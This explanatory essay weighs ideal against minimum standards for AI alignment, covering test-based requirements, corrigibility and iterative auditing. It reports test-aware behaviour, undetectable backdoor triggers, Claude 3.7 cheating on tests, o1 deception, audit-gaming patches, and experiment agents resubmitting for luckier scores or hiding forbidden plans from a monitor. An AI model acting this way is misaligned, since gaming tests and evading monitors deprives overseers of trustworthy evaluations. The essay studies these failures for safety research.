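Simmons is still right that someone who considers only the next step can get stuck. People can look further ahead without describing a perfect society by preferring steps they can learn from and easily undo. For example, a law that expires unless parliament renews it is easier to reverse than a clause that the constitution protects permanently. Gaus favoured an open society, in which people with different ideals explore different possibilities and learn from one another. However, when rules are easy to change,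 people can easily wreck them as well as improve them.

### Why resembling the ideal can make things worse

Economists were the first to find another problem with Rawls's benchmark. An ideal market has to meet several conditions at once. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. A market that meets more of the conditions may be worse than one that meets fewer.

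A polluting monopoly is a simple case. Suppose customers will buy Q units of a product at a price of 12 − Q. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 4 in damage to the neighbours. The ideal market has competition and a pollution tax equal to the damage. Total welfare is what the product is worth to customers, minus production costs and damage.

| | Units sold | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 5 | 17.5 |
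| Competition, no tax | 10 | 10 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 3 | 13.5 |
| Competition with the tax | 6 | 18 |

A polluting monopoly raises its price by restricting output, which also limits the pollution. Introducing competition alone doubles the pollution, while a pollution tax alone makes the monopoly cut its output too far. Either reform by itself seems to bring the market closer to the ideal but leaves people worse off, while both together produce the best result.

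The effect depends on how much damage each unit does. If each unit caused damage of only 2, introducing competition without a tax would raise welfare from 27.5 to 30. The theory of the second best is therefore a reason to check how reforms interact, but it gives no general reason to avoid partial ones.

These results count against Rawls's benchmark if closeness to the ideal means sharing its features. They are a much weaker objection to Sen, because we can tell that 17.5 is more than 10 without knowing about the 18. But the table is also a small rugged landscape. A government that tried one reform at a time, and kept only those that helped, would reject both and stay with the untaxed monopoly. That would leave it only 0.5 short of the 18 here, but to find the better policy it would have to try both reforms together.

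### Fairness metrics as small ideals

A version of this debate has taken place over computer systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place or parole. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, which measure how far a system departs from some kind of equality between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes this as ideal theory on a small scale, in which researchers imagine a fair world, choose a number to represent the distance from it, and adjust the system to reduce that number.

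One of their examples concerns graduate admissions to a computer science programme. In the fair world, the system ignores gender and favours men and women equally often. Lipton and other colleagues had found in 2018 that a system trained to do both used an applicant's subfield as a stand-in for gender. It favoured applicants to subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. It achieved equality overall by penalising women in the subfields with the fewest women. We can see that this is a poor way to help women without a theory of the ideal university.

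Closing one gap can also open another. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from one group meet the entry requirements, but only 20 of 100 from a second group do, because their schools were worse. A system that judged everyone correctly would admit the groups at different rates. To admit 35 from each, it would have to turn away 15 qualified people from the first group and accept 15 unqualified people from the second. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude from mathematical results of this kind that an admissions office can't remove every inequality the schools produced, because it controls only its own decisions, and that it needs some reason to work on one gap before another. Some readers drew the broader conclusion that fairness is impossible.

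A metric can also miss an injustice completely. For example, a judge who denies parole to everyone without reading the files treats all groups the same. And because many papers call their metrics definitions of fairness, a company that meets one can claim that its product is fair. The hiring firm Pymetrics relied on a single metric when it said that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias." Developers could similarly claim that an AI system is "aligned" because it meets one metric.

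Fazelpour and Lipton keep a role for ideals but, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, treat them as hypotheses about what would solve a particular problem. People should revise an ideal if it doesn't help those who complained. Their approach requires knowing what caused the problem and how a remedy would affect everyone involved. They admit that such knowledge takes expertise and value judgements, so their approach is not an easy alternative to a metric.

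Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, offers two explanations for why the field keeps returning to ideals. He suggests that scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue, but would find it much harder to agree on what it requires in a real case. This fits the published codes of AI ethics that Gabriel cited, which agreed on principles but differed over their meaning. Estrada also thinks that abstract work is comfortable for researchers whose field depends on the technology industry for money, because it draws attention away from labour conditions and the industry's power. This second explanation is an interpretation, and he offers no data showing that funding shapes what researchers study. He wants researchers to start from the people whom a technology harms.

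### Leaving the future to later people

In the debate on superintelligence, Carlsmith's view is closest to Sen's. He thinks discussions of alignment have focused too much on settling everything in advance, and writes that "it is not for us to solve the whole future". His criticism also covers indirect solutions, which try to guarantee that later people or AIs will get the future right. He would rather put people a few years from now in a position to get safe help from superintelligent AI while they keep trying to understand and shape their situation themselves.

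Simmons could object that even this step may lead the wrong way, because people who rely on AI for advice might gradually lose the ability to judge it. Carlsmith recognises a similar danger. AI systems may soon make choices that people can hardly follow, which would tempt people to defer to AI on more and more decisions. He proposes aiming for conditions under which people can keep choosing well. That is still a long-term aim, and somebody has to decide what choosing well involves, but it requires much less foresight than describing the best possible future.

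### What a minimum standard needs

Comparisons alone don't provide a minimum standard. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, points out that to choose among real alternatives, people only need to rank them from less to more just, without drawing a line between just and unjust. A minimum standard does draw a line, which needs its own justification, perhaps the amount of harm that people are prepared to accept. But the line doesn't require an ideal, just as a fairground can set a minimum height for a ride without knowing who the world's tallest person is.

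To raise a minimum standard sensibly, people need reliable comparisons between the present system and possible changes to it. The theory of second best implies that they should compare whole systems in the setting where people will use them, because a feature that would belong in a perfect system may do harm in an imperfect one. Errors also add up over repeated comparisons. If judges get each comparison right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they have only about a 35 percent chance of getting ten in a row right.

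They also need a way back from dead ends. In Gaus's row of societies, suppose people raise the minimum standard to 5 as soon as they reach 5. Every society on the way to 9 now fails the standard. A rule that the standard may only go up would keep them at 5, even though it sounds like a safeguard. They could lower the standard for a while, or let a few volunteers try the societies worth 4 and 2 while everybody else stays at 5. The volunteers would bear the hardship of finding out what lies beyond, and they would need to be able to return.

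Some steps cannot be corrected afterwards. Switching on a superintelligence would be one of them if the assumption behind the argument for exactly right values is true, and nobody could correct the system once it was running. People would then have to judge beforehand whether it was good enough. Sen's examples offer little help with that, because a country can repeal a bad insurance scheme.

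## How can a minimum standard be stated and tested?

A minimum standard is precise if two people who apply it to the same system get the same answer. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a mathematical form for such standards, called Aligned-PAC learning. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory from the 1980s about how many examples a learner needs before its rule will probably work on new examples of the same kind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in its training will also meet requirements it has never encountered.

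Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that an exact target sometimes exists. In mathematics, a sound proof checker tests exactly what people want, a valid proof. But nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula. Imitating human drivers is an obvious proxy, but many of them roll slowly through stop signs. The two researchers think it is much easier to write a large collection of specific requirements than one formula for everything.

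### Requirements with separate thresholds

Each requirement has three parts. A loss, ℓ, is a number that is higher when the system does worse. A distribution, D, specifies which situations count and how likely each one is. A threshold, τ, is the highest average loss that is acceptable. The whole family of requirements has a distribution of its own, T, which gives some requirements more weight than others. The aim is to find a system, h, that minimises the chance of violating a requirement drawn from T:

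Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ]

Suppose a self-driving car has to meet two requirements, each measured by a loss from 0 to 1. The loss for ordinary driving is how far the car departs from good human driving, and the loss for hazards is the share of them that the car hits. Hazards make up 0.1 percent of all driving.

| | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
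|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in ordinary driving | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Loss in hazards | 0.02 | **0.20** | 0.01 |
| Average loss over all driving | none | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Requirements met | | one | both |

A developer who looked only at average loss would choose model A, which hits one hazard in five. Model A would have the lower average loss unless hazards made up more than 17 percent of driving. Under Aligned-PAC, only model B passes, because performance above the standard in ordinary driving cannot offset model A's failure in hazards.

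Giving hazards more weight in the average would fix this case but not others. If both requirements counted equally, model B would average 0.05. But a third model with losses of 0 and 0.04 would win with an average of 0.02, even though it hits twice as many hazards as the threshold allows.

The thresholds don't prevent every bad trade-off. If a hundred requirements have equal weight, a system that fails one vital requirement scores better than a system that fails two trivial ones, because the objective counts violations. The score is also the same whether the car hits 3 percent of hazards or 90 percent. The designers can give vital requirements more weight or make some compulsory.

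People can raise such a standard without knowing what perfect driving is. They might lower the hazard threshold to 0.005 next year, which model B would fail, or add a requirement about cyclists.

### How many tests are enough

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua check whether good training results are misleading by comparing the system's violations on the training requirements with its violations on the whole family. They call the difference the mis-alignment gap. To calculate it, they square the amount by which the system exceeds each threshold, counting zero if it doesn't exceed it. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements.

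Their first theorem gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the developer needs 3,506 fresh requirements from the whole family, with 10 examples of each. The developer also draws 3,506 times from the training requirements, with repeats allowed, and tests 10 new examples each time. That makes 70,120 examples in total.

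Testing many requirements limits the error from an unrepresentative selection. Testing several examples of each requirement limits how much noise inflates the measured violations. If a system's true loss is exactly at the threshold, a sample that overstates the loss registers as a violation, but a sample that understates it does not offset that violation.

The theorem measures squared violations, so an error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds. Model A exceeds the hazard threshold by 0.18, which is only 0.032 when squared. Even if it missed every threshold in the family by that much, the test might not distinguish it from a perfect system. An error of 0.01 would be small enough to reveal violations of that size, but the same formula then requires about 70 million examples. With a method that tests most requirements roughly and a few thoroughly, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² rather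 than 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

They also describe a simpler pass/fail test, which suits a minimum standard better. The developer draws 60 requirements from the family, tries 35 examples of each, and accepts the system only if its measured loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose the system violates more than 10 percent of the requirements in the family by more than 0.1. Thirty-five examples have at least an even chance of revealing such a violation, so each draw has at least a 5 percent chance of failing the system. The chance that the system passes all 60 draws is then below 5 percent.

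This test takes only 2,100 examples, but a car that hits 11 percent of hazards can pass when the limit is 2 percent, because the excess is below the margin of 0.1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 3,466 examples per requirement, or about 208,000 in total. A small test can also reject a good system. Model B hits 1 percent of hazards, so it has a 30 percent chance of hitting at least one of 35. A single collision would put its measured loss at 2.9 percent, above the limit.

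Both guarantees hold only if the developer finishes the system before drawing the tests. If engineers study the failures and change the car, they need to draw new tests, not rerun the old ones, before they can make the same claim.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also offer a way to train for many thresholds at once. Their method repeatedly trains a model, giving more weight to the requirements that the model fails, then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. It assumes that some model can meet every requirement with room to spare, and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model. In the driving example, model B has only 0.01 to spare on each requirement, so their theorem would call for about 1.3 million rounds of training, even if each round found the best possible model. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer rounds may be enough in practice. However, the theorem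 covers only the requirements used in training. The main question that *Alignment via Generalization* leaves open is how many requirements a system must be trained on before it will reliably meet new ones.

### Who writes the requirements

All these guarantees depend on the chosen family of requirements. If one requirement in a hundred concerns hazards and the rest concern comfort, a test of 60 random requirements will omit hazards 55 percent of the time. The test would be working as designed, since the designers gave hazards a weight of only 1 percent. A company could get the same result by writing dozens of near-duplicates of the requirements its car already meets.

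Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements and look for missing ones by studying failures. They warn that the generator and the system under test may miss the same cases. For example, if both learned from driving recordings with hardly any cyclists at night, the generator may never include such cyclists in a requirement, and the car may pass without being able to detect them.

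Someone still has to decide whose objections set the minimum standard, but the mathematics makes that decision easier to examine. An outsider who has the list can object that it lacks night-time cyclists and propose a threshold, whereas a company's claim that its car is "aligned with human values" gives them little to dispute. The outsider needs access to both the list and its weights to do this.

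### When use differs from testing

Suppose a safety engineer sat in the passenger seat during every test drive of a self-driving car. The car might have learned to brake for hazards, or to brake for them only when someone is in that seat. Both rules fit every test, but they differ when the seat is empty.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Nothing in the data rules out a network that swaps its answers when the pixel is yellow. The standard theorems of PAC learning don't rule it out either, because they assume that the data in training and in use come from the same distribution.

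Aaronson and colleagues prove that good results can carry over under a weaker assumption. Training and use have to match only on the features that the correct rule or the system's learned rule depends on. If neither rule depends on a car's colour, testing only white cars does no harm. The theorem applies to rules that depend on few features, which Aaronson and colleagues regard as a form of Occam's razor. But a developer who relies on the theorem has to know which features the system uses, and test results alone may not reveal that.

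Some differences between testing and use are just gaps in coverage. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. If snow appears in one test out of 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90 percent chance that none has included snow.

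Aligned-PAC handles this case well if someone thinks of snow, because they can then write a requirement whose distribution consists entirely of snowy roads, however rare those are in ordinary driving. The method doesn't help if nobody knows what triggers the bad behaviour. Srivastava proves that evaluators can miss a trigger scattered unpredictably among the possible inputs, even if they use earlier results to choose each test. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a system could also contain a trigger that works like a password. The password would appear in the users' environment, but no feasible amount of testing would find it.

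These are worst cases, and they don't show that training produces such systems. A more ordinary worry is a system that can tell when someone is testing it, as some models apparently can. If it behaves well only during tests, more tests of the same sort make the result more precise but no more relevant to its behavior in use. Srivastava concludes that evaluators sometimes need other evidence, such as monitoring in use or measurements of the system's internal states. By his formula, estimating the risk in use to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 15,400 samples using a probe with a quality of 0.8 out of 1. Someone would first have to build a probe that detects the right internal state.

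### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Before people can test a system, they must agree on how to score it. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi studies what that agreement requires in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026, first circulated in 2025). In his model, a group of N agents, both humans and AIs, has M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and they exchange messages until every pair roughly agrees on the expected score for every objective. If the tolerance, ε, is 0.05, two agents who expect a car's safety score to be 0.82 and 0.85 already agree. The model allows a small probability, δ, that the agents fail to reach agreement.

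Nayebi proves that in some cases, any method of reaching agreement must exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, roughly because every pair has to agree. The bound holds even if the agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi gives a method that still reaches agreement, though the resources it needs also grow with the number of possible states. A world described by only 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million states.

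He infers that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people should agree on a small list of values instead. He adds that, for agents with limited computing power, any feasible amount of sampling will miss rare and dangerous states. He therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety, much as the hazard requirement does for the car.

The formula supports the advice to keep the list short more than it supports calling the problem "intractable". A thousand objectives take a thousand times as much work as one, which is a lot but hardly impossible. The work becomes unmanageable if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if each state of the world needs its own. Nayebi mentions this possibility, but his theorem doesn't establish that human values require so many objectives. One rule, such as a ban on hitting pedestrians, can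 cover a vast number of states. The squared term comes from requiring every pair to agree. If a thousand people each had to agree only with one AI system, there would be a thousand pairs to settle instead of about half a million.

The bound also gives little reason to settle for a loose match. The minimum depends on the logarithm of the tolerance, so tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the minimum. The bound therefore counts against an end-state definition mainly because the ideal may contain a great many values, rather than because a system would have to match each one closely.

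In Nayebi's model, the objectives are given. His agents may disagree about how safe a car is, but not about whether safety belongs on the list or how to weigh it against speed. The model therefore does not cover how to choose a short list. A short list is also risky when the optimiser is powerful, because the optimiser may sacrifice whatever the list omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of catastrophic proxies.

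Nayebi's preference for few objectives is compatible with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's preference for many requirements, because people could agree on a handful of objectives, such as avoiding collisions, and generate thousands of requirements from each. The number of requirements drawn for the pass/fail test does not depend on the size of the family, so 60 draws work as well for a million requirements as for a thousand. People might still argue about whether a particular requirement is a fair test of the objective, and neither theory accounts for such disputes.

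### Thresholds on behaviour, motives and outcomes

The limits in the driving example apply to behaviour, which is what tests measure most directly. Other minimum standards limit the risk of an outcome. Suppose a fleet of cars handles a million driving situations a day, of which a thousand are hazards. If all the cars use model B, they will have about 10 collisions a day. A city that tolerates at most 15 a day would accept this fleet but reject one twice the size, although every car would still meet the behavioural threshold. The risk of an outcome depends on the system, how many copies are in use and what other people do.

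Yudkowsky's bar for AGI, which limits the chance of mass death, is also a threshold on an outcome. It concerns what people ultimately care about, but nobody can measure that chance by repeating the event thousands of times. The available estimates are mostly personal judgements. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That figure covers the whole industry, so a developer could not use it to judge whether a particular model is safe enough.

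A standard can also set a threshold for a system's motives, as Christiano's definition does. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) aims for motives good enough to prevent rogue behaviour even where the system could get away with it, which is far less than complete alignment. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers cannot safely test whether a powerful system meets such a standard by giving it a real chance to seize control, so they have to infer its motives from how it behaves when it has no such chance, or from its internal workings.

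Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua once put more weight on the cause of misalignment. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) argued that a formal account of alignment must separate "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment, or it would count all technology as unsafe. Aligned-PAC avoids that result by setting acceptable levels of loss instead. It counts a violation the same whether the system planned it or caused it by mistake. That is enough for a car that misjudges ice, but the cause matters for a system that might be waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, because it affects whether good behaviour in tests will continue in use.

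Meeting one of these thresholds does not guarantee meeting another. To infer motives from a behavioural test, a developer has to argue that the system would act the same way if it could escape the consequences. To predict outcomes, the developer also has to estimate how often the system will face each kind of situation and how much harm each failure would do.

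## Can an imperfectly aligned system be corrected step by step?

A system can meet a minimum standard and still have faults. Anyone who accepts such a standard expects developers to find and fix the faults later, in that system or its successor. That plan fails if the system resists correction, or if nobody notices a fault until it has done permanent harm.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that people should stop thinking of alignment as a narrow target. He described a corrigible AI as one that accepts correction and shutdown, keeps people informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control of their resources. He claimed that such an AI would tend to become more corrigible over time, so corrigible systems would lie in a "basin of attraction", a range of starting points that all lead to the same place.

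He argues that most agents would prefer successors that share their own goals, so an AI with a distorted picture of its overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI would instead want its successor to share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want that understanding to improve.

Suppose an AI's error could be measured in points, and an AI with 20 or more was no longer corrigible. The first system has 10 points, and each new generation adds 2. If every system keeps the error it inherits, the fifth successor reaches 20. If each generation helps people remove half of the error it inherited, the total falls to 7, then 5.5, and settles near 4. But a single change of training method that added 20 points would still push the system past the limit. Christiano compared this gradual correction to walking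 along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. The walkers stay on course unless they jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

He also had to explain why the first system would start inside the basin. He relied on what he called act-based agents, which consider the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that the agent be corrigible. Such an agent switches off when the overseer presses the shutdown button because that is what the overseer wants at that moment. It doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want the button to work and don't want to be lied to. An AI that accepted correction only as a means to long-term values would be much less reliable, because if its values differed even slightly from the overseer's, the two could become adversaries.

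Christiano called his argument informal and admitted that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility. He also granted that if an AI has to learn corrigibility, what it learned may break down in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky thought people should not rely on corrigibility unless it was simple enough for them to formalise and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than humans might reinterpret the idea once it became smarter. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than be a separate principle that the AI might reconsider. Neither could test his view of how such an AI would work internally, because nobody had built one.

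### Getting AI to do the research

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that researchers aim for a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. In this case, the product would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Using one system to help align the next is called bootstrapping. Leike argued that humans might never find a complete solution by themselves and might not need to.

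The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It could do useful research without access to the open internet and without telling people everything it knew. Leike was optimistic mainly because people often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with one. He worried that a very similar system might speed up AI development in general more than it sped up alignment research.

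How well this works depends on how often reviewers accept bad proposals. Suppose one proposal in a hundred would work, and reviewers accept 90 percent of good proposals and 5 percent of bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, they accept 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, so only 15 percent of what they accept would work. If they accepted only 0.1 percent of bad proposals, the figure would be 90 percent. Critics of the plan pointed out that an AI trained to win reviewers' approval may learn to write more convincing proposals instead of better ones. The reviewers' error rate would then rise as the AI improved.

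Leike has since become more optimistic, writing in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been unsure whether alignment would survive the large increase in reinforcement learning, because a model that learns by trial and error on tasks might pick up goals of its own and hide them. Some early results were worrying. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

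### Train, audit, rewind and retry

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan for aligning AI systems that are about as capable as human experts. Developers audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once, such as testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and reading its written reasoning. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to a point in training before the problem arose, change something and try again. When the audits stop finding problems, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If they keep failing in the same way, they are supposed to change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

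In a small example from Anthropic, audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found that the model was gaming its programming tasks. Changes to the training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and Leike described the finished model as fond of cheating on tests.

The plan assumes that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of rounds and that the resulting model will then very probably be aligned. We can examine the second assumption with a simple calculation. Let f be the share of training attempts that produce a flawed model, and d the share of flawed models that the audits catch. If the audits never reject a good model, then

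share of passing models that are flawed = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

| Attempts that are flawed | Flawed models that audits catch | Passing models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |

If the attempts are independent, more rounds don't improve these figures. A developer who rejects one model and starts again will eventually get a model that passes, but that model has the same 9 percent chance of being flawed as one that passed on the first attempt. To lower that chance, the developer has to improve the audits or the training. The figures also depend heavily on how often training goes wrong, which nobody knows for future systems.

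Using several audits helps if they catch different flaws. Six independent audits that each catch half of all flawed models would together miss one in 64 of them, and about 1.5 percent of passing models would be flawed. But if a tenth of the flawed models are invisible to all six audits, about 10 percent of passing models are flawed, and adding more audits of the same kind hardly helps.

In practice, attempts are not independent, because developers learn from each failure, which can make things better or worse. Suppose 50 of 100 projects produce a flawed model, and audits catch 45 of them. The developers patch all 45. If four-fifths of the patches cure the flaw and the rest only teach the model to pass the audit, 9 patched models still have hidden flaws. With the 5 that the audits missed, 14 percent of the models are flawed, compared with about 9 percent if the developers had started again.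 With these numbers, patching is better only if fewer than about 9 percent of patches hide the flaw.

Anthropic recognises this danger. Each round of the loop slightly favours models that can get past the audits. With only two or three audits, a few rounds might be enough to select a dangerous model, while developers with many excellent audits might be able to run the loop thousands of times. The plan means largely giving up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and Anthropic expects it to stop working for systems that reason much better than people do. It hopes that by then developers will have trustworthy AI systems to help with the research, as in Leike's plan.

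### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think step-by-step correction will fail when it matters most. In an online supplement to the book, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they say they don't see it that way. They think people who really understood the subject could build an AI with some tolerance for error.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that people can safely learn only from AIs too weak to do irreparable damage. They argue that the first AI nobody can stop will differ from those in many important ways, and that developers will have to allow for all the differences in advance. If developers get it wrong, they will not get a second try. Slow progress doesn't remove the problem, because there will still be a first such system. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might be only a little more capable than humans.

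They also don't think a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly good outcome. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time may do so for reasons that don't hold once it has more power. The research agent asked to end malaria might have an excellent average record, with honest help on 9,999 tasks, and still use the ten-thousandth to copy itself out of the laboratory.

Jeremy Gillen makes a related argument against Christiano's basin in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He imagines engineers building a new kind of cargo ship that they can test only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag. But the customer needs a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the lake can't produce one. The engineers need a theory of waves, salt and metal fatigue to work out how strong each part must be.

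Gillen is concerned with what happens once an AI has helped run large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. It might then discover desires it had no reason to consider before, or drop habits that had made it look well behaved. A corrigible AI would report such problems if it knew about them, but it may be no better than its developers at predicting how it will change. Gillen expects testing to remove the visible problems quickly and then "run out of fuel". He thinks this way of building AGI is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining faults that tests would miss, and he admits that this can lead people to overestimate the risk by inventing far-fetched ones.

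Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, used to be more hopeful. In *0. CAST* (2024), he proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Unlike Christiano, he didn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training on people's immediate preferences. But he thought it was nearly unique among useful goals, because an AI that had this goal would not try to protect the goal from change. An almost corrigible AI would therefore help people make it fully corrigible.

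A year later, after conversations with Gillen and others, Harms published a list of serious flaws in his own proposal. He now thought the image of a basin hid an ambiguity about what counts as "close". An AI may behave in a way that is close to corrigible, yet fixing the remaining fault might require a completely different design. A change that large could easily throw the AI out of the basin.

Harms also found a mistake in his mathematics. His formula was supposed to reward an AI for giving people power. It took a score for an imagined situation in which people's actions didn't reflect their real values, and subtracted a score for one in which they did. An AI could get a high total by serving people in the first situation and ruining the world in the second, which is the normal one. None of the researchers who had read the proposal seemed to have noticed. Harms still thinks corrigibility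 is a more promising target than the full set of human values, because a near miss might be recoverable.

The writer Michael Dickens's objection to bootstrapping doesn't rely on any theory of how AI minds work. He argues that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are in effect admitting that they don't know how to do it themselves. They intend to use an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and failure could kill everyone. He thinks no sensible engineer would accept such a plan, and that companies should say openly that they would rather slow down. He acknowledges one defence, that a less careful company would otherwise get there first.

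Dickens's argument is a good reason to want more time, but it doesn't show that bootstrapping is worse than other ways of using it. Human researchers working alone would face the same problem without knowing how hard it is. Transformer cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. That is still very high, but his view implies that the risk depends a great deal on how much people do to reduce it.

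Defenders of iteration also point to the record so far. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment had clearly been impossible to catch with thorough testing before release. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Its author would find it hard to choose between the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of an average human. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

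This record is evidence that developers can correct the faults they see. It is much weaker evidence about hidden faults, because a flaw that passes every test doesn't appear in the record until it causes trouble. Developers can learn something about their blind spots by planting flaws on purpose. Anthropic proposes that one team build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all the audits. If the team succeeds, the audits need to be improved. If it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, since a model might be misaligned in ways the team didn't think of.

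### An experiment with automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of Leike's plan. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten faults in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

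Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research, propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and all five agents could see the result. The score was the share of the gap the method had closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 60 percent an ordinary average would give. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

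Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always helped in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

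For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20 percent. These figures exaggerate the difference because they compare the best methods from long searches with the average of single ideas. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception was 20 percent better than the best human idea.

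The conditions also favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had been equally good, and chance typically moved a score by 3 points, the luckiest would still have scored about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

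Another experiment came closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on Petri, which also provided the final score. Opus 4.8 scored only 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index of AI capabilities, so we can learn little from the experiment about supervising a much stronger successor.

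A monitor found 39 cases of agents cheating among the 1,601 methods in the main experiments. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

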